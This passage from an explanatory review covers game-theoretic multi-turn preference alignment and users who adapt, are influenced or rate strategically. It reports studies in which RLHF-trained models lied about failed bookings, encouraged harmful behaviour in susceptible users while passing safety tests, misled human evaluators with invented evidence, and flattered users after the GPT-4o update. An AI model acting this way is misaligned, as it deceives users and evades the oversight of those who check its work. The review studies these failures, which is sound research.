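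This can bring back the problem with clarifying questions. In the running-plan example, asking wins only 20% of the comparisons after the first turn. If it then wins 60% after every later turn, its total beats that of an immediate plan only when the conversation lasts more than four turns. With fewer than four turns, the model scores higher by sending a plan immediately, even though that plan is unsuitable half the time.

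Their main algorithm, OMPO, is "optimistic" in the sense that each player acts on a forecast of the opponent's next policy. If the payoff of an action was *g*ₜ₋₁ in the last round and is *g*ₜ in this one, the player updates as if it were

2*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁,

which assumes that the latest change will continue. Matching pennies shows why this helps. With ordinary small steps of size η, the squared distance from equilibrium grew by a factor of 1 + η² each round. With the forecast, it shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η². For η = 0.1, an outward spiral of 1% per step becomes an inward one of 1%, without any penalty for leaving a reference policy.

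Wu and colleagues prove that OMPO finds an ε-Nash equilibrium after at most

10*H* · log(1/*d*) / (βε)

updates. Here β is the step size and *d* is a lower bound on how often the starting policy reaches any transcript and reply. Their simpler algorithm, MPO, needs a number of updates proportional to *H*⁴/ε². Halving the permitted error therefore doubles OMPO's work but quadruples MPO's. The improvement in *H* is less dramatic than it looks, because longer transcripts are rarer and log(1/*d*) grows with their length. The guarantee also concerns a policy built from the average of all rounds, unlike MTPO's. The journal version, *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2026), reports the same dependence on ε.

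In ten small random grid worlds, where a program can calculate everything exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000. This result directly supports the theorem.

The language-model results are harder to connect to it. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, for three rounds and tested it on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn tasks. GPT-4o mini scored each turn from 1 to 10.

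| Method, best of up to three rounds | Average | Clarifying unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.22 | 5.82 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 6.36 | 5.64 |
| SPPO on whole conversations | 6.58 | 6.09 |
| Step-DPO, turn by turn | 6.55 | 6.39 |
| MPO | 6.74 | 6.18 |
| OMPO | 6.78 | 6.19 |

OMPO had the highest average, but its lead over MPO was only 0.04 points. Step-DPO did better on tasks that require the model to ask for clarification.

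Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of feedback. After one round, MPO scored 6.63 with a judgement at each turn and 6.46 with a judgement of the finished conversation. This seems to contradict Shani and colleagues, but the tasks differ. In MT-Bench-101, consecutive questions are often nearly unrelated, so a poor third answer adds only noise to a judgement of the first. The benchmark also supplies the user's messages, so a good question from the model can't draw out a useful reply. In Shani and colleagues' teaching task, the teacher's first question can change the rest of the lesson.

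On mathematics problems, where each turn is a step of reasoning and there is no user, OMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.6% to 87.8% on one test and from 55.4% to 57.9% on a harder one. An earlier method that used GPT-4 to locate the first mistake in each solution achieved about the same accuracy. Wu and colleagues used only judgements of the final result, since the last step contains the answer.

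### From the theorems to the programs

Both convergence theorems assume that the program can set the probability of every message in every transcript separately, has the exact *Q*-values, and uses a fixed preference model. The programs used to train language models differ from these assumptions in several ways.

| | MTPO's program | OMPO's program |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A neural network, in which changing one reply changes others | The same |
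| *Q*-values | Estimates from a second network and sampled conversations | In the conversation test, the preference at the current turn only |
| Update | Leaves out the term that keeps the policy near its last version | Fits the new probabilities approximately and replaces a normalising constant with a fixed number |
| Policy tested | The latest, as in the theorem | The latest, where the theorem covers the average |

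OMPO's shortcut for *Q* is the most important of these. A full *Q*-value would include a reply's effect on all later turns, but OMPO keeps only the current turn. This reduces the method to a series of single-reply games, so the conversation results can't show that planning ahead works. Wu and colleagues report that using the whole remaining conversation helped slightly in the first two rounds and made little difference by the third.

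Shani and colleagues justify dropping MTPO's stability term by arguing that the penalty for leaving the reference already stabilizes training. Whether it does depends on the penalty's strength and the step size. In matching pennies, a penalty of strength 0.0025 stops the circling only if the step size stays below about 0.005. This shows that a weak penalty can't replace the missing term at every step size, but not that MTPO's implementation circles, because a neural network's learning rate is a different quantity. Shani and colleagues expect that restoring the term would help, and leave this to later work.

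Some work from 2026 partly fills this gap. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the latest policy converges, both for parameterised policies and for tables of probabilities. But it concerns training under several objectives, including safety, rather than a game between conversations. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves its results for log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of a reply's probability is, up to a normalising constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. Some of its experiments train only the last layer of a language model to stay close to this assumption.

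Assuming a known preference model causes a different problem. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses treat the game as known and address only how fast an algorithm solves it. If the model has to learn the preferences during training, it must also try replies and face opponents for which its estimates are still poor. For example, two policies that never ask questions will produce no comparisons involving questions. They can then tie indefinitely, and the preference model will have no data to show that both would lose to a policy that asks.

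### The user stays the same

In all these theorems, the user is part of the environment. The equilibrium is between two versions of the model, and π\* is the policy that no other version can beat when both interact with one particular user policy. The user's policy need not be a best reply to π\*, or even a sensible one.

The proof for MTPO relies on the user staying fixed at several points. The user's probabilities cancel in the penalty only because both policies face the same user. The *Q*-values average over the user's future messages, so they are wrong if those messages change. A bound on the distance to π\* is also of little use if π\* changes with the user.

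In the running-plan example, suppose the model has learned to ask about injuries, and users grow tired of its questions. If an unanswered question wins only 30% of comparisons with an immediate plan, asking remains the better policy only while more than two thirds of users answer. If fewer answer, the model loses to the policy it replaced, even if its training reached the equilibrium exactly.

The user's side could also learn. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses self-play in which the same model takes every role in a conversation, so the other participants change whenever the model does. This removes the fixed environment that MTPO's theorem requires. Adding the user as another player in the preference game also removes the two-player zero-sum structure that these proofs need. For alignment games with many players, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports that there is no general guarantee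 that self-play with small regret reaches a Nash equilibrium, though it proves weaker results for the games it studies.

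## Users who adapt, are influenced or give strategic feedback

Preference games use people's judgements as payoffs, on the assumption that training doesn't change those judgements and that the judgements reflect what is good for people. But users sometimes approve of replies that harm them, and an assistant can change what users want. Users also learn from experience, and some may rate replies dishonestly to steer the next model.

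### Approval that differs from benefit

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings. Honest replies earn an average approval of 0.70 from everyone. Flattery earns 0.90 from a tenth of users and 0.50 from the rest. A model that flatters everyone gets only 0.54, so it does better to be honest. But a model that can recognise the susceptible tenth will flatter only them and get

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.72.

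Suppose an honest reply is really worth 0.70 to any user and flattery is worth 0.10. The susceptible users then lose most of the benefit of the assistant, but the developer sees only the ratings, which rise slightly. If 2% of users are susceptible, average approval rises to just 0.704. The developer would need about 100,000 ratings of each version to distinguish that change from chance, and even then it would look like an improvement.

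Flattery can earn more even when it is uncertain whether a user is susceptible. If the user is susceptible with probability *p*, flattery earns 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0.70 when *p* exceeds one half. Being rare therefore doesn't protect susceptible users if their messages show that they are probably susceptible.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and other language models rated the conversations as those users would. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns.

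Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant's tool for booking trips failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The assistant got bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

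They then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

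The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced harm in the therapy setting but improved test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking more often, which is harder to detect.

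Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It examines conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs or weaken their control over their own decisions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This suggests that real users sometimes reward replies that could harm them, although people who rate chats may be unusual, and the comparison doesn't show what a model would learn from their ratings.

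### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

Paid evaluators can also approve bad replies, even when they are trying to judge correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The model either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

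| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the second case, evaluators would have done better by choosing between the two answers at random. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that evaluators typically wrote.

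The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the time limits made this a hard test, and more time would probably have reduced the errors. The models were also small and dated from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with newer ones. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the results to illustrate a theory of sudden changes in policy, but it reinterprets the old data and includes no new human study.

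*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) looks at how a bias in people's comparisons passes into the reward model and then grows in the policy. In an example with invented numbers, people prefer an agreeable falsehood to an honest correction 62% of the time, which gives the falsehood a lead of about half a point in a Bradley–Terry reward model. The starting model writes the falsehood 20% of the time, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the falsehood by *e*⁵, or about 148, so the new model writes it 97% of the time.

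The paper's remedy is to choose the policy closest to the trained one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that agree with users no more than the starting model did. In the example, this would return the falsehood's probability to 20% without changing the relative probabilities of different honest replies. But developers must be able to recognise the kind of agreement they want to limit. The rule wouldn't prevent a model from hiding a failed booking by talking the user out of the trip.

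### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

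In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said earlier, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

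Automated tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

This is the only case here in which a company links a new approval signal to worse behaviour in a deployed model. But the evidence is limited, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. Its account doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings, or whether the model targeted particular users, as happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

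### Judging a reply by what follows

One remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the value of advice depends on what happens when the user acts on it, which people often can't judge at the end of a chat. The method simulates those consequences and asks for feedback after showing them. The paper reports that this matches users' real interests better than training on immediate ratings.

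In the booking example, a user who has arrived at the airport without a ticket will no longer give the lie a high rating. To describe this accurately, the game needs two payoffs, one for approval at the end of the chat and one for the eventual benefit, which developers still have to measure. Hindsight simulation relies on the simulator, rather than the rater, to predict the consequences correctly. It works best when the consequences are easy to check, as with a booking, and less well when advice affects someone's health years later.

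Ratings given in hindsight are also reliable only if the person looking back has the right standards. If the assistant has changed that person's standards, a favourable rating may only reflect that change.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process by adding a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can now change both the situation *s* and the person, with probability

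*P*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, so two versions of the same person can judge the same event differently.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but seeing the theories once makes him a believer, and from then on he rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will therefore convert him whenever there are more than two steps. The best policy depends on whether it is judged by Bob's original preferences or by the ones he has after he is converted.

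| Whose judgement counts | Best policy | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Convert him if there are more than two steps | The new preferences pay for the change that he didn't want |
| Bob at the end | Convert him, even in a single step | His original wishes count for nothing |
| Bob at the start | Leave him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keep him one | He can't change his mind |
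| Every version of Bob, who must all do at least as well as with no system | Do nothing | In many cases this rules out any useful action |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be practical. They think ordinary RLHF is closest to letting the final version of the person judge, because people compare replies after reading them.

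Judging the assistant by the person's original preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In another of their examples, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition keeps encouraging him, and he ends up unhappy.

Choosing a time horizon raises a similar problem. Suppose that changing someone's preferences loses *C* points once and gains ε points at every later step. The change is worth making if more than *C*/ε steps follow it, however small ε is. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that maximise ratings over time. But short horizons can encourage other kinds of influence, such as misleading headlines that get clicks but later lose readers' trust. Training on whole conversations avoids some of this but can reward slow persuasion.

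This undermines the usual way of judging whether an equilibrium is good. If one player's policy can change the payoffs, we have to decide which payoffs to use before we can check for a Nash equilibrium. Once Bob is a believer, he and the system can settle into a pattern that gives both high payoffs, even though he would have rejected it before.

Whether the original Bob is the right judge depends on whether the influence on him was legitimate, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone. The same payoffs could describe a beginner who hates practising the piano and is later glad that a teacher insisted.

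A richer game can predict these changes, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging them. In Cai and colleagues' version, values are a hidden state that evolves over time, and a single function scores the whole sequence. Someone still has to decide how that function weighs the person's earlier values against their later ones. More data about the user wouldn't settle this, because the problem remains even in Carroll and colleagues' analysis, which assumes that all of the person's possible preferences are known.

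Their examples are deliberately simple and contain no data from real people, but a simple counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail. They also compare each policy with an assistant that does nothing, and it isn't clear what doing nothing means when someone has asked a chatbot a question.

### Do people learn how to use an assistant?

Users can also change their behaviour while wanting the same things as before. They may learn to write better prompts or to recognise which answers to trust. A Stackelberg model that treats users as followers relies on this kind of learning.

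People adapted quickly in the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, where they had immediate feedback. In ordinary chats, by contrast, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot largely kept their habits over time. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and they completed up to 2% more of their tasks. Users as a group became more like the heaviest users, but mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.

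Whether users change their habits matters for the earlier idea of committing to a model that answers immediately. With that model, terse users who switch to detailed prompts get 0.8 and the rest get 0.4, compared with 0.7 from a model that asks questions. Committing therefore raises the average only if more than three quarters of terse users switch. If habits are as persistent as the Copilot data suggests, a model that adapts to the prompt is much safer.

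The same data also complicates training against a fixed user. New users can change the average user policy even when no individual's policy changes, so a simulator can become outdated.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, also provides some evidence about trust. Participants in all conditions rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions and felt closer to it. They also disclosed more about themselves, although the study does not show whether closeness caused this. The higher ratings do not show that participants became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which a receiver in a signalling game has to learn.

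*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) tracked heavy users on at least 14 separate days. It used automatic classifiers to detect signs of emotional use, such as pet names, and fitted a trend for each person. The trend was flat or falling for most people but rising for a small group, which an average would hide, as in the flattery example. The trends don't show whether the chatbot caused the change or whether these people's lives had changed in other ways.

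The longitudinal evidence is limited. It covers a few products and mostly measures behaviour or opinions, and none of these studies varies the assistant's policy to see whether users move to their best reply. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) gives a conceptual account of user and chatbot adapting to each other until their exchanges become routine, but does not measure this adaptation.

A single user counts as a player if the assistant remembers past chats, because that user's messages, unlike a newspaper reader's reactions, change how they are treated later. The user and the assistant can then both keep changing, which creates the convergence problems of any game in which both players learn.

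A richer game could let users learn instead of assuming that they never change. Experiments can measure how quickly users learn and what they learn from, but until someone runs them, the richer model's account of how people change is a guess.

### Raters who misreport

A person who knows that ratings will shape the next model may have a reason to lie about their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the other raters do.

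In one of their examples, a model can write one of two replies, which differ in two features. Call the features accuracy and warmth.

| | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | ½ | ½ |
| Reply B | ¾ | 0 |

The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, their reported value for A drops to 0. The totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B, and the method chooses B. The first rater's real payoff rises from ½ to ¾, while the second rater's falls from ½ to 0.

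Preference games have the same weakness. In the earlier example, 45% of people ranked the replies A, B, C, 35% ranked them B, C, A, and 20% ranked them C, A, B. The equilibrium policy mostly wrote A and rarely wrote B. If the 35% group pretends to prefer C to B, then C beats both other replies by 55% to 45%, and the policy always writes C. The group gives up its small chance of getting B, but it never gets A, the reply it likes least.

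Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible average payoff with *k* raters. They treat raters as voters and use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if there are three or more possible outcomes, a deterministic voting rule that no voter can manipulate must let a single voter decide.

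Suppose ten raters judge two of the possible replies. The rater who decides values the first at 1 and the second at 0.99, while the other nine value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The method selects the first reply, for an average payoff of 0.1, although the second would have averaged almost 1. Picking the deciding rater at random doesn't avoid the problem in general, because raters can each have a different favourite but share an excellent second choice.

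Better guarantees require stronger assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's payoff is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. It allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result.

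Using the median discourages raters from exaggerating. If a rater wants more warmth and the median is already positive, claiming to want it even more changes nothing. If the median is negative, the rater is already above it, so exaggerating doesn't move it. When the weights are estimated, raters still have a small incentive to lie. This incentive shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

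The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. It fails in the example with accuracy and warmth, where getting more of one means accepting less of the other. Many real choices involve a similar trade-off. For example, a reply can't be both very short and very thorough.

The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the model can set a feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and the feature has a weight of 0.1 for 51% of raters and −1 for the other 49%. The median weight is positive, so the method sets the feature to 1, for an average payoff of −0.44. Setting it to −1 would have given +0.44.

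Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best average payoff as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which happens when the weights are spread symmetrically around their average. In this lopsided example, the gap between the median and the average remains however many raters take part, although they state the supporting lemma for such distributions too.

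With more raters, a developer also needs more comparisons from each one. The part of the error bound that comes from estimating weights is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. To keep it constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons per rater, or eight times as many in total.

Other methods pay raters for reports that turn out to be useful, or give some raters more weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and paying everyone who clicks a thumbs-up button would be hard. Their own guarantee applies only to a rater who acts alone, so it doesn't cover groups that coordinate or one person who uses many accounts.

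Treating raters as players therefore removes their incentive to lie only under these assumptions. It also does not correct for raters who are honest but mistaken. If a rater sincerely prefers flattery, a mechanism that elicits truthful feedback would train the model to flatter.
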